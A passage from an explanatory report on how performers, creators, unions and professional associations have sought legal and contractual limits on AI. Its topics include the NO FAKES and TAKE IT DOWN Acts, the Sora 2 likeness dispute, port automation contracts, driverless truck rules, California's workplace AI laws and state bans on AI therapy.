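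The bill then stalled. On September 30 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips the formal vote but fails if one senator objects. Cruz objected, asking whether the bill might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. Coons replied that the bill had been through hearings, technical assistance and markups, and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

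Cruz had let the bill through committee in June, so his objection may have had as much to do with a wider quarrel with Blackburn as with the bill itself. Blackburn had been negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine NO FAKES and child safety rules with limited preemption, meaning that federal law would override some state laws on the same subject. Cruz told Trump over the summer that the package could not realistically pass the Senate. He and Blackburn had also fallen out in 2025 over a proposal to stop states from regulating AI.

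The objection blocked quick passage, but the bill stayed on the Senate's calendar. Its supporters need either Cruz's agreement or several days of floor time, and the House has to pass it too. If both chambers haven't passed it when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to start again without Tillis, who didn't run for re-election.

### The free speech dispute

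The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is the bill's most persistent opponent. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026), an appeal to supporters, contends that the bill creates a broad property right in someone's "look, voice, and general style" and would add another layer of censorship to existing takedown systems. The worry is that a cautious platform will delete whatever draws a complaint, because it could owe a large sum if it wrongly keeps a replica online but loses almost nothing if it wrongly removes a parody. NetChoice, a technology industry group, makes the same point about incentives.

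The bill's supporters reply that it exempts parody, news and documentaries. The 2026 revision also lets people contest a removal, and an amendment in committee limits liability when a replica happens to resemble someone who isn't famous. Padilla told the committee that the new text was much improved, but he still wanted the duties on music services, game developers and smaller platforms better tailored.

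These changes help parodists who are willing to fight a removal, but they do less for those who give up after the first one, who are probably more common. Applying the exemptions also takes judgement, and a platform that receives thousands of notices a day won't spend long deciding whether a video is satire. It isn't possible to tell from the bill's text how much lawful speech would be removed.

EFF also warns that the bill could hurt performers. If a likeness can be licensed as property, a background actor who signs a release on set could find that someone else controls her face for years, backed by federal law. Complete Music Update's *Music industry happy as NO FAKES Act progresses further in US Congress* (2026) reports this objection, along with supporters' confidence that the limits on licences deal with it. The ten-year cap and the written description do limit licences, but ten years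 is most of a career for many actors, and a performer without a union or lawyer might accept a long description of uses as readily as a short one.

### A deepfake law that did pass

Congress has enacted one law on AI copies of people, and its most visible campaigners were teenage girls and their parents. In autumn 2023, boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey used AI to make fake nude images of classmates. Elliston Berry in Texas and Francesca Mani in New Jersey, both 14, began speaking publicly about it with their mothers. The two girls testified at a hearing Senator Ted Cruz held in Dallas, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*.

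Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish a person's intimate images without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's notice. Individuals can't sue under the act. Prosecutors bring the criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

Senator Ted Cruz tried to pass the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent in September 2024. His speech, in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024), opens with a girl who was too ashamed to return to school and whose parents complained to a social media company without success. Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, objected, and Cruz objected to NO FAKES two years later. The Hill's *Cruz gets heated after Booker blocks deepfake revenge porn bill* (2024) presented Booker's objection as a sign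 that Democrats didn't want to give Cruz a victory before his re-election vote. The Senate passed the bill after the election and again in the new Congress, the House approved it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up their removal systems.

The families gave the bill witnesses whom few politicians would want to oppose, but much of the organising came from the Senate. After Cruz became chair of the Commerce Committee in January 2025, his office rallied public interest groups and helped persuade Snapchat and Meta to back the bill, according to a TIME article that Capitol Releases reproduces. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI advocacy group, told the magazine that Cruz had put "an unbelievable amount of muscle" into it. Melania Trump's public support also helped. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which works with victims and had campaigned for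 years to make such images a crime, warned that the takedown rule was open to abuse. The families probably did much to get the problem onto the agenda, but Cruz deserves more of the credit for the law's passage.

That law covers only sexual images. NO FAKES would cover fake endorsements and cloned songs.

### Sora 2 and Bryan Cranston

In autumn 2025 performers got a quicker result from OpenAI than they had from Congress. On September 30 the company released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app. A living person's face and voice were supposed to be available only if that person had opted in by recording themselves for a feature called cameo. Copyrighted characters could be used unless the rights holders objected.

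Users filled the app with well-known cartoon characters within days. The studios' trade association and the big talent agencies protested. On October 3 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more detailed control, closer to the opt-in rule for faces. In mid-October the company also stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos.

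The rule on living people had also failed. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, found that users had generated his voice and likeness without his consent and took the matter to SAG-AFTRA. On October 20, Cranston, the union, OpenAI, the agencies CAA and United Talent Agency, and the Association of Talent Agents issued a joint statement. In it, OpenAI expressed regret for "unintentional generations", said it had strengthened its guardrails against copying people who hadn't opted in, and promised to deal quickly with complaints.

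The same statement says that opt-in had been OpenAI's policy from the start. The performers won better enforcement of a rule the company already claimed to follow, and a public admission that the rule had failed. They got no contract, no payment and no independent check. The timing supports crediting Cranston and the union with the tighter guardrails, but the agencies also signed the statement, and OpenAI hoped to work with their clients.

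It's hard to tell how well the new guardrails worked, because OpenAI published no figures on unauthorised likenesses before or after the change. In November the consumer group Public Citizen asked the company to withdraw Sora 2, arguing that the tool lacked adequate protection against deepfakes. In December Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora, in a deal that excluded actors' faces and voices. Then, in March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut the Sora app, and the Disney deal collapsed too. News reports explained the closure mainly by the cost of computing power and the company's turn towards business products, so performers can't claim credit for it. Other companies' video generators remain available, and the October statement doesn't bind those companies.

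### Whose laws are these?

Performers usually had allies when they asked for these likeness laws. According to Senator Marsha Blackburn's announcement, the endorsers of NO FAKES when senators introduced it in 2024 included SAG-AFTRA and the Authors Guild, as well as the three major record companies, Disney, the Motion Picture Association, two leading talent agencies, OpenAI and IBM. By 2026, YouTube, TikTok, the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, had also endorsed it. Spotify welcomed the improvements to the bill but said there was "still work to do".

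Each of these businesses has its own reason to want the bill. A star's voice may be a label's most valuable asset, and cloned songs compete with the label's recordings. Agencies earn commission when clients license their likenesses. For platforms, the bill replaces future state laws on digital replicas with one federal rule, though NetChoice complains that this still falls short of the uniform standard the bill's sponsors promised. The bill also poses little threat to OpenAI, because its ban on tools covers products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas, and a general-purpose video generator isn't one.

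The main changes in the 2026 revision of the NO FAKES Act were a procedure for contesting removals, an exemption for libraries and researchers, and technical fixes for music streaming, none of which performers had demanded. Two days before the committee voted, Fuster (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* that the union had gathered more than 16,000 signatures on an open letter. But EFF was already urging people to oppose the bill in that committee on June 9, so the letter can hardly be the reason the vote took place. Musicians lobbied too, and more than 20 artists met Senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch that spring. Some of the pressure came from the record labels, whose trade body, RIAA, stresses in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) that the White House's legislative framework for AI also supports the bill.

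The ELVIS Act looks even more like an industry law. Tennessee's Republican governor proposed it in a state whose capital's economy depends partly on recorded music. The record labels' trade body campaigned for it, and it gave labels the power to sue. Tennessee might well have passed it without the unions.

SAG-AFTRA sponsored AB 2602, which in California means that it proposed the bill and worked for its passage. The test of a "reasonably specific description" appeared in the union's 2023 contract with the studios before it appeared in California's law and New York's. The wording did not come from labels or agencies. The studios had less reason to fight a rule they were already following for union members, while the union had a strong reason to stop non-union productions from undercutting it. The 2023 strike therefore seems to have helped change state law as well as the contract, though only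 for a narrow set of agreements.

### Britain's creators and the opt-out

Creators have had less success where AI companies stood to lose something. In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. Its preferred option would have let AI companies train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had reserved the rights. Existing British law allows copying for this purpose without permission only for non-commercial research. Creators objected that they shouldn't bear the burden of opting out, since a photographer, for example, can't attach a reservation to every copy of her picture that other people have posted.

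The campaign was large and unusually well known. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released an album of recordings of empty studios. National newspapers, which had their own articles to protect, ran a joint campaign called Make It Fair on their front pages. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa were among more than 400 who signed a letter to the prime minister in May.

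Parliament was then considering a data bill that had little to do with copyright. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords as an independent, proposed amendments to it that would have made AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used, so that owners could enforce existing law. The Lords repeatedly backed versions of these amendments that spring, and each time the government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove them. The Lords eventually gave way, as the unelected chamber does by convention.

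The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 without requiring AI developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works. Creators got what seemed a lesser concession, a requirement that the government publish within nine months an economic assessment and a report on the use of copyrighted works in AI development.

The campaign's success came later and outside the Act. Of those who answered the consultation through its online form, 88 percent wanted AI companies to need a licence in every case, and 3 percent supported the government's preferred option. When ministers published the required report in March 2026, they said they no longer had a preferred option, but they didn't commit to a licensing law or to Kidron's disclosure rule.

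Creators therefore seem to have stopped a change in the law, which is easier than making one. The opt-out plan also had few defenders, because large AI developers had asked for a broader exception that would not require them to honour opt-outs. Even so, ministers had said they preferred the plan, had the votes to pass it, and dropped it after a year of sustained protest, so the campaign deserves much of the credit. The existing law remains hard to use. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the British maker of an image generator, but abandoned its main claim about training for lack of evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. In November 2025 the High Court rejected most of the remaining claims.

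### What a lawsuit got

American authors got money by going to court. In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for using their books without permission. Their case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, depended on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use because it was highly transformative, and that Anthropic could scan books it had bought. But he held that fair use didn't excuse the company for downloading millions of books from pirate sites and keeping them in a central library. In July he let the authors represent a class of copyright owners whose books were in the pirated collections. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so a trial over hundreds of thousands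 of books could have ruined the company.

Anthropic settled in September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. Publishers share the payments with authors for many titles. The authors won a large payment from an AI company in about a year, which no creators' campaign had achieved through a legislature, but they won it mostly because of how Anthropic had acquired the books. The settlement covers past conduct and doesn't license future training. Under Alsup's reading of fair use, Anthropic wouldn't need a licence for books it buys.

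## Have unions in other industries limited AI at work?

Unions outside entertainment have sought both contracts for their own members and laws for everyone, as performers have. Most can't halt an industry as writers and actors did in 2023, but dockworkers can, because a port strike stops trade within hours.

### The dockworkers' contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers at about 35 ports on the US East and Gulf Coasts. It bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents port employers and shipping lines. Before their contract expired in September 2024, the union declared that it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. (A semi-automated crane does part of its work by itself and a human operator does the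 rest.) In June 2024, the union broke off talks after finding that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, used an automated gate to process trucks without union labour.

The dockworkers struck for three days in October and returned to work after being promised a 62 percent raise over six years. The two sides had until January 15 to settle the dispute over automation. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, met the union's leaders and publicly opposed port automation. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reported that the two sides reached a deal shortly before the deadline. Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved it, and *Done Deal* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the parties signed it on March 11, 2025. The contract runs until September 30, 2030.

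The dockworkers' six-year contract gives ports more leeway to bring in technology but requires them to hire new workers when they do, and it still rules out full automation, according to Fortune's *Dockworkers approve 6-year contract* (2025). A joint New Technology Committee handles disputes over new machines. Any it can't settle go to binding arbitration within 30 days, according to a union official quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025). USMX's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) also requires employers to train workers on new equipment and keeps the 2018 contract's terms except where the settlement changes them.

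The 2018 contract already banned fully automated terminals, and it barred semi-automated equipment until both sides had agreed on staffing. The new contract keeps the ban, but the union seems to have made a concession on semi-automated cranes, because an arbitrator can now settle disagreements that the union could previously leave unresolved. In return, employers accepted a duty to hire. Harold Daggett, the ILA's president, said the contract gave "full protections against automation". The World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to union leaders, called it a plan for union officials to help the companies drive workers off the ports gradually. The contract protects the number of jobs for six years but lets the work itself change, so neither description fits it very well.

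Dockworkers on the West Coast belong to a different union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which took the opposite approach. According to the employers' account in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025), the union has let employers automate terminals since 2008 in return for better benefits, and the contract includes a pay guarantee. Several terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated much of their container handling. Dockworkers on both coasts do similar work and have similar power to strike, so the difference is probably due in large part to what each union chose to ask for.

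The ILA deserves most of the credit for its automation terms, since employers wanted more freedom to automate and the union had just shown that it would strike. Trump's statement gave employers less reason to expect federal help if the union struck again.

### Notice, consultation and veto

Few other unions have clauses this strong. The Culinary Workers Union, which represents hotel and casino staff in Las Vegas, threatened to strike in November 2023 and won up to six months' notice of technology that would affect jobs, along with free retraining and severance pay for workers who lose their jobs to it. A month later, the Communications Workers of America reached an agreement with Microsoft covering video game testers at its subsidiary ZeniMax. Microsoft must tell the union when AI may affect the testers' work, and the union can ask to bargain over it.

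It is harder to say how common such clauses are. The UC Berkeley Labor Center's *Negotiating Tech* is a searchable collection of more than 500 technology clauses from about 175 American union contracts. Many of them concern technology in general and would cover AI without mentioning it. The Labor Center picked contracts that had technology clauses, so the collection shows what some unions have negotiated but not what share of all union contracts include such clauses. Only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, so even a clause in every union contract would not cover most workplaces.

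The clauses differ mainly in whether they give notice, consultation or a veto. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health care company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, that she had struggled with software that scores her empathy, because she has a hoarse voice. Suppose a call centre plans to introduce software like this:

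- With a right to notice, the union learns 90 days ahead that the software is coming. It can warn members and prepare grievances, but the software starts on the planned date.
- With a right to consultation, managers must also explain how the scoring works and hear the union's objections. The union might get them to exempt people with voice conditions, but the managers can listen politely and change nothing.
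- With a veto, the software can't start until the union agrees. The union can demand that scores never count towards discipline, and management has to accept that, offer something else or give up the software.

In practice, an arbitrator decides the outcome of many union vetoes, as now happens when dockworkers object to semi-automated cranes. This still gives unions much more power than consultation, because the employer has to persuade someone other than itself.

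Even without these clauses, US federal labour law generally requires a unionised employer to bargain before it changes working conditions. But many contracts include a "management rights" clause in which the union gives up much of its right to bargain over such changes, and employers often rely on it when they bring in software.

### Spanish riders and German works councils

European unions can often build on existing legal rights. In many countries, employees elect works councils, which represent everyone at a workplace, whether or not they belong to a union.

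In Spain the dispute was over algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price and evaluate work. Food delivery platforms classed their riders as self-employed, and unions wanted them treated as employees who could find out how the app ranked them. In 2021 the two large union federations, CCOO and UGT, negotiated what became the Rider Law with the government and the main employers' organisations. It presumes that delivery riders are employees. It also requires companies in every industry to tell works councils the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or firing. An early draft would have made companies file their algorithms in a public register, but employers resisted and the final law left it out.

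In December 2021 Just Eat's Spanish business signed an agreement with both federations that went further than the law. It set up a joint committee on the algorithm and promised human oversight of it. The riders got information and consultation but no power to stop a change. Glovo, the largest platform, was slower to comply with the law. It kept most of its riders self-employed despite heavy fines, and announced only in December 2024 that it would hire them.

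German works councils have a narrow veto. Employers need the council's consent to introduce technology capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, and if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Courts read "capable" broadly, so the rule covers most workplace software. In January 2024, however, a labour court in Hamburg refused to let a works council block the use of ChatGPT at a company. The council objected to the tool itself, but German law gave it a say only over monitoring. There was none in this case, because staff used private accounts in a web browser and the employer couldn't see what they did.

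*Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) also provides some evidence on whether such powers change how technology is introduced. It used a 2016 survey of German workplaces, in which those with works councils had less digital technology on average. But among workplaces where many employees did physically demanding work, those with councils had more, which suggests that councils resist some technologies and welcome others. The study compares workplaces at one point in time, so other differences between those with and without councils could explain the results. It also predates generative AI.

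*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) found that worker representatives at telecom call centres in Germany and Norway had limited how managers could use data on individual performance, partly by invoking data protection law. These limits are closer to what AI clauses aim for, but the evidence comes from a few companies in two countries with strong unions.

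### Human drivers in autonomous trucks

The Teamsters, the main union of American truck drivers, went to legislatures because a contract with one freight company can't stop another from running trucks without drivers. In California they demanded that a trained person ride in every heavy self-driving vehicle. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already banned self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds from public roads, but the union wanted a law that the DMV couldn't undo. According to *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026), the DMV's ban owed much to union objections.

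| Year | Measure | What it would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AB 316 | Require a human safety operator in self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds | Newsom vetoed it |
| 2024 | AB 2286 | Largely the same | Newsom vetoed it |
| 2025 | AB 33 | Ban driverless delivery of goods to homes and businesses | Passed the Assembly, stalled in the Senate |
| 2026 | DMV regulations | Allow heavy trucks to operate without a driver | In force; Teamsters suing |

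Governor Gavin Newsom argued in 2023 that the bill was unnecessary because the DMV already had the authority to regulate heavy vehicles. He gave much the same reason for the 2024 veto, a month after the DMV had published draft rules. His business development office had also warned that the 2023 bill would push companies out of the state. Both bills had passed by wide margins, but California's legislature hasn't overridden a governor's veto since about 1980, so the union couldn't get past Newsom.

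AB 33 was narrower, covering only deliveries, but tougher, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's analysis, *AB 33* (2025). It passed the Assembly that spring, and a senator had it moved to the inactive file in September, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025).

The DMV's rules of April 28, 2026, then allowed driverless trucks, which the union had tried to prevent. A manufacturer must first drive 500,000 miles with a test driver, at least 100,000 of them in California, and then another 500,000 without one before it can get a permit for commercial use. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists loads that still need a driver, including hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized freight and household moves.

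In August the Teamsters (2026) sued to have the rules repealed. They argue that the DMV avoided a required study of jobs by using a shortcut meant for changes with less than $50 million in economic impact. According to the lawsuit, the DMV claimed that the rules would not eliminate a single job. Days later the state issued its first permits to test self-driving trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Xavier Becerra promised during his campaign for governor to reverse the rules, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027.

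Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, sided with the Teamsters and, citing safety, vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have allowed self-driving vehicles. The legislature overrode the second veto, but the law required a human in the heaviest trucks until mid-2026. The Teamsters have delayed driverless trucks in some places and slowed testing, but they haven't won a permanent requirement for a driver in California or Kentucky.

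### From SB 7 to SB 947

California's union federation got further with SB 7, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have regulated employers' use of automated systems in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He wrote that he shared the author's concern but objected to the bill's "overly broad restrictions" and "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive, a trade publication.

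In 2026 the same senator, Jerry McNerney, introduced SB 947, which the federation and the Teamsters co-sponsored. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and if an employer relies mainly on one, a human must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. It doesn't cover hiring or promotion. Workers can find out whether AI was used against them and ask for the data behind the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), from McNerney's office. The version that passed the Senate in May would also have banned systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) lists no such ban in the law that Newsom signed on September 30.

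If warehouse software flags a worker for dismissal because she packs too slowly, SB 947 requires a manager to check something besides the score, perhaps her shift records, which might show that the conveyor broke down twice that week. But a manager with forty flags to clear before lunch may just click to confirm each one. The requirement's effect will depend largely on what courts and regulators accept as corroboration.

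Newsom signed three other union-sponsored bills on workplace AI that day. SB 951 makes employers disclose in mass layoff notices when AI has wholly or substantially caused the job losses. AB 1883 bans surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. That ban might cover empathy scoring like Pillion's, unless employers can persuade a court that the software grades only her phrasing. AB 1331 bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms. When it was introduced in 2025, it also covered break rooms and other off-duty spaces.

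Some less publicised bills go further and forbid replacing people. Earlier in September Newsom signed a ban on replacing California State University faculty with AI, a requirement that public school employees be human, and a rule that businesses connect customers to a human within 15 minutes of being asked. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists the bills with their union sponsors. Unions counted seven wins among the nine AI bills they had prioritised, according to Johnson. Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers.

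The unions wrote or sponsored these bills, so they deserve the credit for getting them onto the agenda and through the legislature. One likely reason Newsom changed his mind is that union leaders had told him his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president, as he is widely expected to do. Another is that SB 947 dropped much of what he had objected to in SB 7, and he could have signed it for that reason alone. Union pressure probably affected how many bills he signed more than the content of any one of them.

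None of the four workplace laws had changed an employer's behaviour by early December. California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026) explains that new California laws take effect on January 1, 2027, unless they set another date. SB 951 could run into the same problem as New York's layoff notice form, which has asked employers since March 2025 whether AI or automation was a cause. Press reports early in 2026 found that no company had ticked the box.

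Other states have not gone as far. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. Chrissy Lynch, who heads the Massachusetts union federation, called California the first state to pass "meaningful legislation on AI in the workplace" and urged her own state to follow. Lynch has a stake in the issue, but McNerney's office also described SB 947 as the first law of its kind in the country on firing by algorithm.

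### The case against the limits

Employers' complaints in California were mostly about cost. The state Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance expenses and possible penalties. In *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), the California Farm Bureau objected that SB 947 regulated low-risk uses, and that AB 1883 severely restricted productivity monitoring and let employees sue. The unions describe AB 1883 much more narrowly, as a ban on reading emotions and neural data. They defend SB 947 on the grounds that losing a job is serious enough for a person to review the decision first. A company that already reviews its dismissals properly will have little to add under SB 947, so the cost objection applies more to the paperwork than to human review itself.

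The objection from ports and trucking companies is harder to answer because the limits in those industries stop or slow the technology itself. Port operators contend that American ports are falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam and Singapore. The autonomous truck industry argues that its vehicles can save lives and ease a driver shortage, according to the news report *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026). The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, describes the California lawsuit as obstruction by a union that used to adapt to new machines.

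The Teamsters reply that an 80,000-pound truck at highway speed is too dangerous to run unsupervised while companies are still testing the technology, and they cite a poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human on board. They also acknowledge that driverless trucks threaten their members' livelihoods. If the trucks build up a good record over the required test miles, the safety argument will weaken but the jobs argument won't. The dockworkers' contract addresses jobs directly by allowing machines on condition that employers hire. A union can get such terms from employers who have to sign a contract with it, but the Teamsters have no contract with most of the companies building driverless trucks.

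## What have professional associations changed?

Licensed professions have an advantage that truck drivers lack, because the law already reserves part of their work to them. In American states, only a licensed physician may practise medicine, and generally only a lawyer may represent someone else in court. An association that wants a rule on AI can therefore ask the legislature to confirm who may treat, advise or decide. Legislators are used to such bills, and the licensing boards that would enforce them already exist. The rule also doesn't go out of date when the software improves, because it specifies who does the work regardless of how well the software performs.

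Licensing law is weaker against a company that avoids titles reserved for licensed professionals. Its chatbot can console and advise people while the company calls it a companion or an assistant.

### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-IL) led the push for the best-known of these laws. The chapter's appeal to its members, *Protect the Future of Mental Health*, warned that companies were marketing chatbots as clinical care and cited the suicide of a 14-year-old boy after a chatbot had reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The state Senate passed the bill 56–0 in May 2025, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on August 1.

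The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping notes and analysing anonymised data. They need the client's written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session, and a general terms-of-use agreement doesn't count. They can't let AI make therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or hold a therapeutic conversation with a client. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it.

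The act's list of licensed professionals excludes physicians. Read literally, the act would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all, which the legislature can't have intended. The exclusion was more likely meant to keep the limits on AI from applying to doctors, whose state medical society supported the bill.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can fine violators of the state's AI therapy ban up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. It relies on complaints from the public, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, and it seems to have announced no penalty in the law's first sixteen months. The makers of the therapy app Ash responded to the law by blocking users in Illinois.

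It is less clear whether the act covers general-purpose chatbots. NASW-IL (2025) told members that any chatbot offering diagnosis, advice or emotional support now falls under the department's authority. A company like OpenAI could answer that it doesn't offer therapy, and the act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. If that argument succeeds, the act will have removed a product built for mental health from the state while ChatGPT remains available there.

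NASW-IL's claim to credit for the law is unusually clear. It called the bill its own initiative while the bill was still in the legislature, and IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) describes the act as a collaboration between the department, lawmakers and the chapter. The chapter also thanked the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois. But both chambers passed the bill unanimously, so the association may not have faced much resistance.

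### Which states followed

Rhode Island's law is the closest to a copy of Illinois's. *State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by the app maker Veisund, describes the two as almost word for word the same in structure. Nevada's law isn't a copy, since it came into force a month before Illinois's.

| State | Year | Rule for companies | Rule for therapists |
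|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 2025 | Can't present AI as a therapist or program it to do a therapist's work | Can't use AI in direct care |
| Illinois | 2025 | Can't offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Can't let AI hold therapeutic conversations |
| Rhode Island | 2026 | As in Illinois | Can't let AI make therapeutic decisions |
| Vermont | 2026 | Can't offer mental health services unless a professional provides them or they are part of an approved study | Must review and approve what AI produces |
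| Colorado | 2026 | Can't claim that AI provides psychotherapy | Must take part live when AI talks to a client |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Can't advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | None |

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Maine to these six. "Ban" is too strong for some of them. Tennessee's law only restricts what companies claim, and a Colorado company may offer a chatbot for journaling or coaching if it doesn't treat disorders and discloses that it is no substitute for clinical care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and forbids selling what users type.

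The differences between these state laws matter to a therapist who wants to give her patients a chatbot for the nights between appointments. Illinois doesn't allow this. In Colorado she would have to take part in the conversation herself, so the chatbot couldn't help patients when she is unavailable. In Vermont she would have to approve the chatbot's services first, which might be workable if the law lets her approve a set of exercises in advance. In all three states, her patients can use a general chatbot instead.

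Local associations lobbied for some of the copies. The state psychologists' association and the social workers' association gave some of the testimony on Rhode Island's bill listed by FastDemocracy (2026). Two charities that provide mental health services wrote in support, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026). The same announcement covers a companion law on chatbots and suicidal users, a subject on which parents have campaigned more than professionals.

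In California, the state associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, along with the California Behavioral Health Association, sponsored SB 903, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). The bill would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy and limited therapists' own use of AI. It passed the Assembly 74–1 and the Senate 40–0 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026), but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026, the same day he signed the unions' bills on workplace AI.

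### Doctors and insurance denials

Two years earlier, California's doctors succeeded with a bill about insurers. Health insurers often decide in advance whether a treatment is medically necessary, a process called utilization review. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process only sped up payment for routine procedures.

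The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act. According to a California State Senate release, the association had about 50,000 physician members and nobody opposed the bill at that stage. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025.

California law already allowed only a physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) applies this rule to software, which may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds. The clinician must also consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Software that assists the review can't rely solely on data about groups of patients, and the state can inspect the software.

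Suppose a doctor requests a back scan for a patient, and the insurer's software predicts from thousands of similar patients that the patient doesn't need one. The insurer can't deny the scan on that basis. A clinician has to look at her file, which might include a note that she has lost feeling in one leg.

The law sets no minimum time for a review, so a hurried clinician could confirm the software's suggestions one after another, much as a manager could under SB 947. Regulators have some means of catching this because they audit denial rates, and they can choose the size of a fine, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*. A health plan that wilfully breaks the rules commits a crime.

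SB 1120 also leaves out many patients. Federal law largely exempts employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves from state insurance rules, and these employers' plans cover roughly two thirds of Americans with insurance through work. SB 1120 also doesn't apply to Medicare, the federal programme for older people. In January 2026 Medicare began using companies with AI tools to review certain treatments in six states, although it leaves denials to human clinicians.

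Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar limits on insurers in 2025. The medical association deserves much of the credit for California's law, since it wrote the demand, supplied witnesses and got nearly all of what it asked for into the statute. But it was asking for a modest extension of a rule that insurers already had to follow, and news reports of wrongful denials had already made insurers unpopular.

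### Psychologists' appeals to regulators

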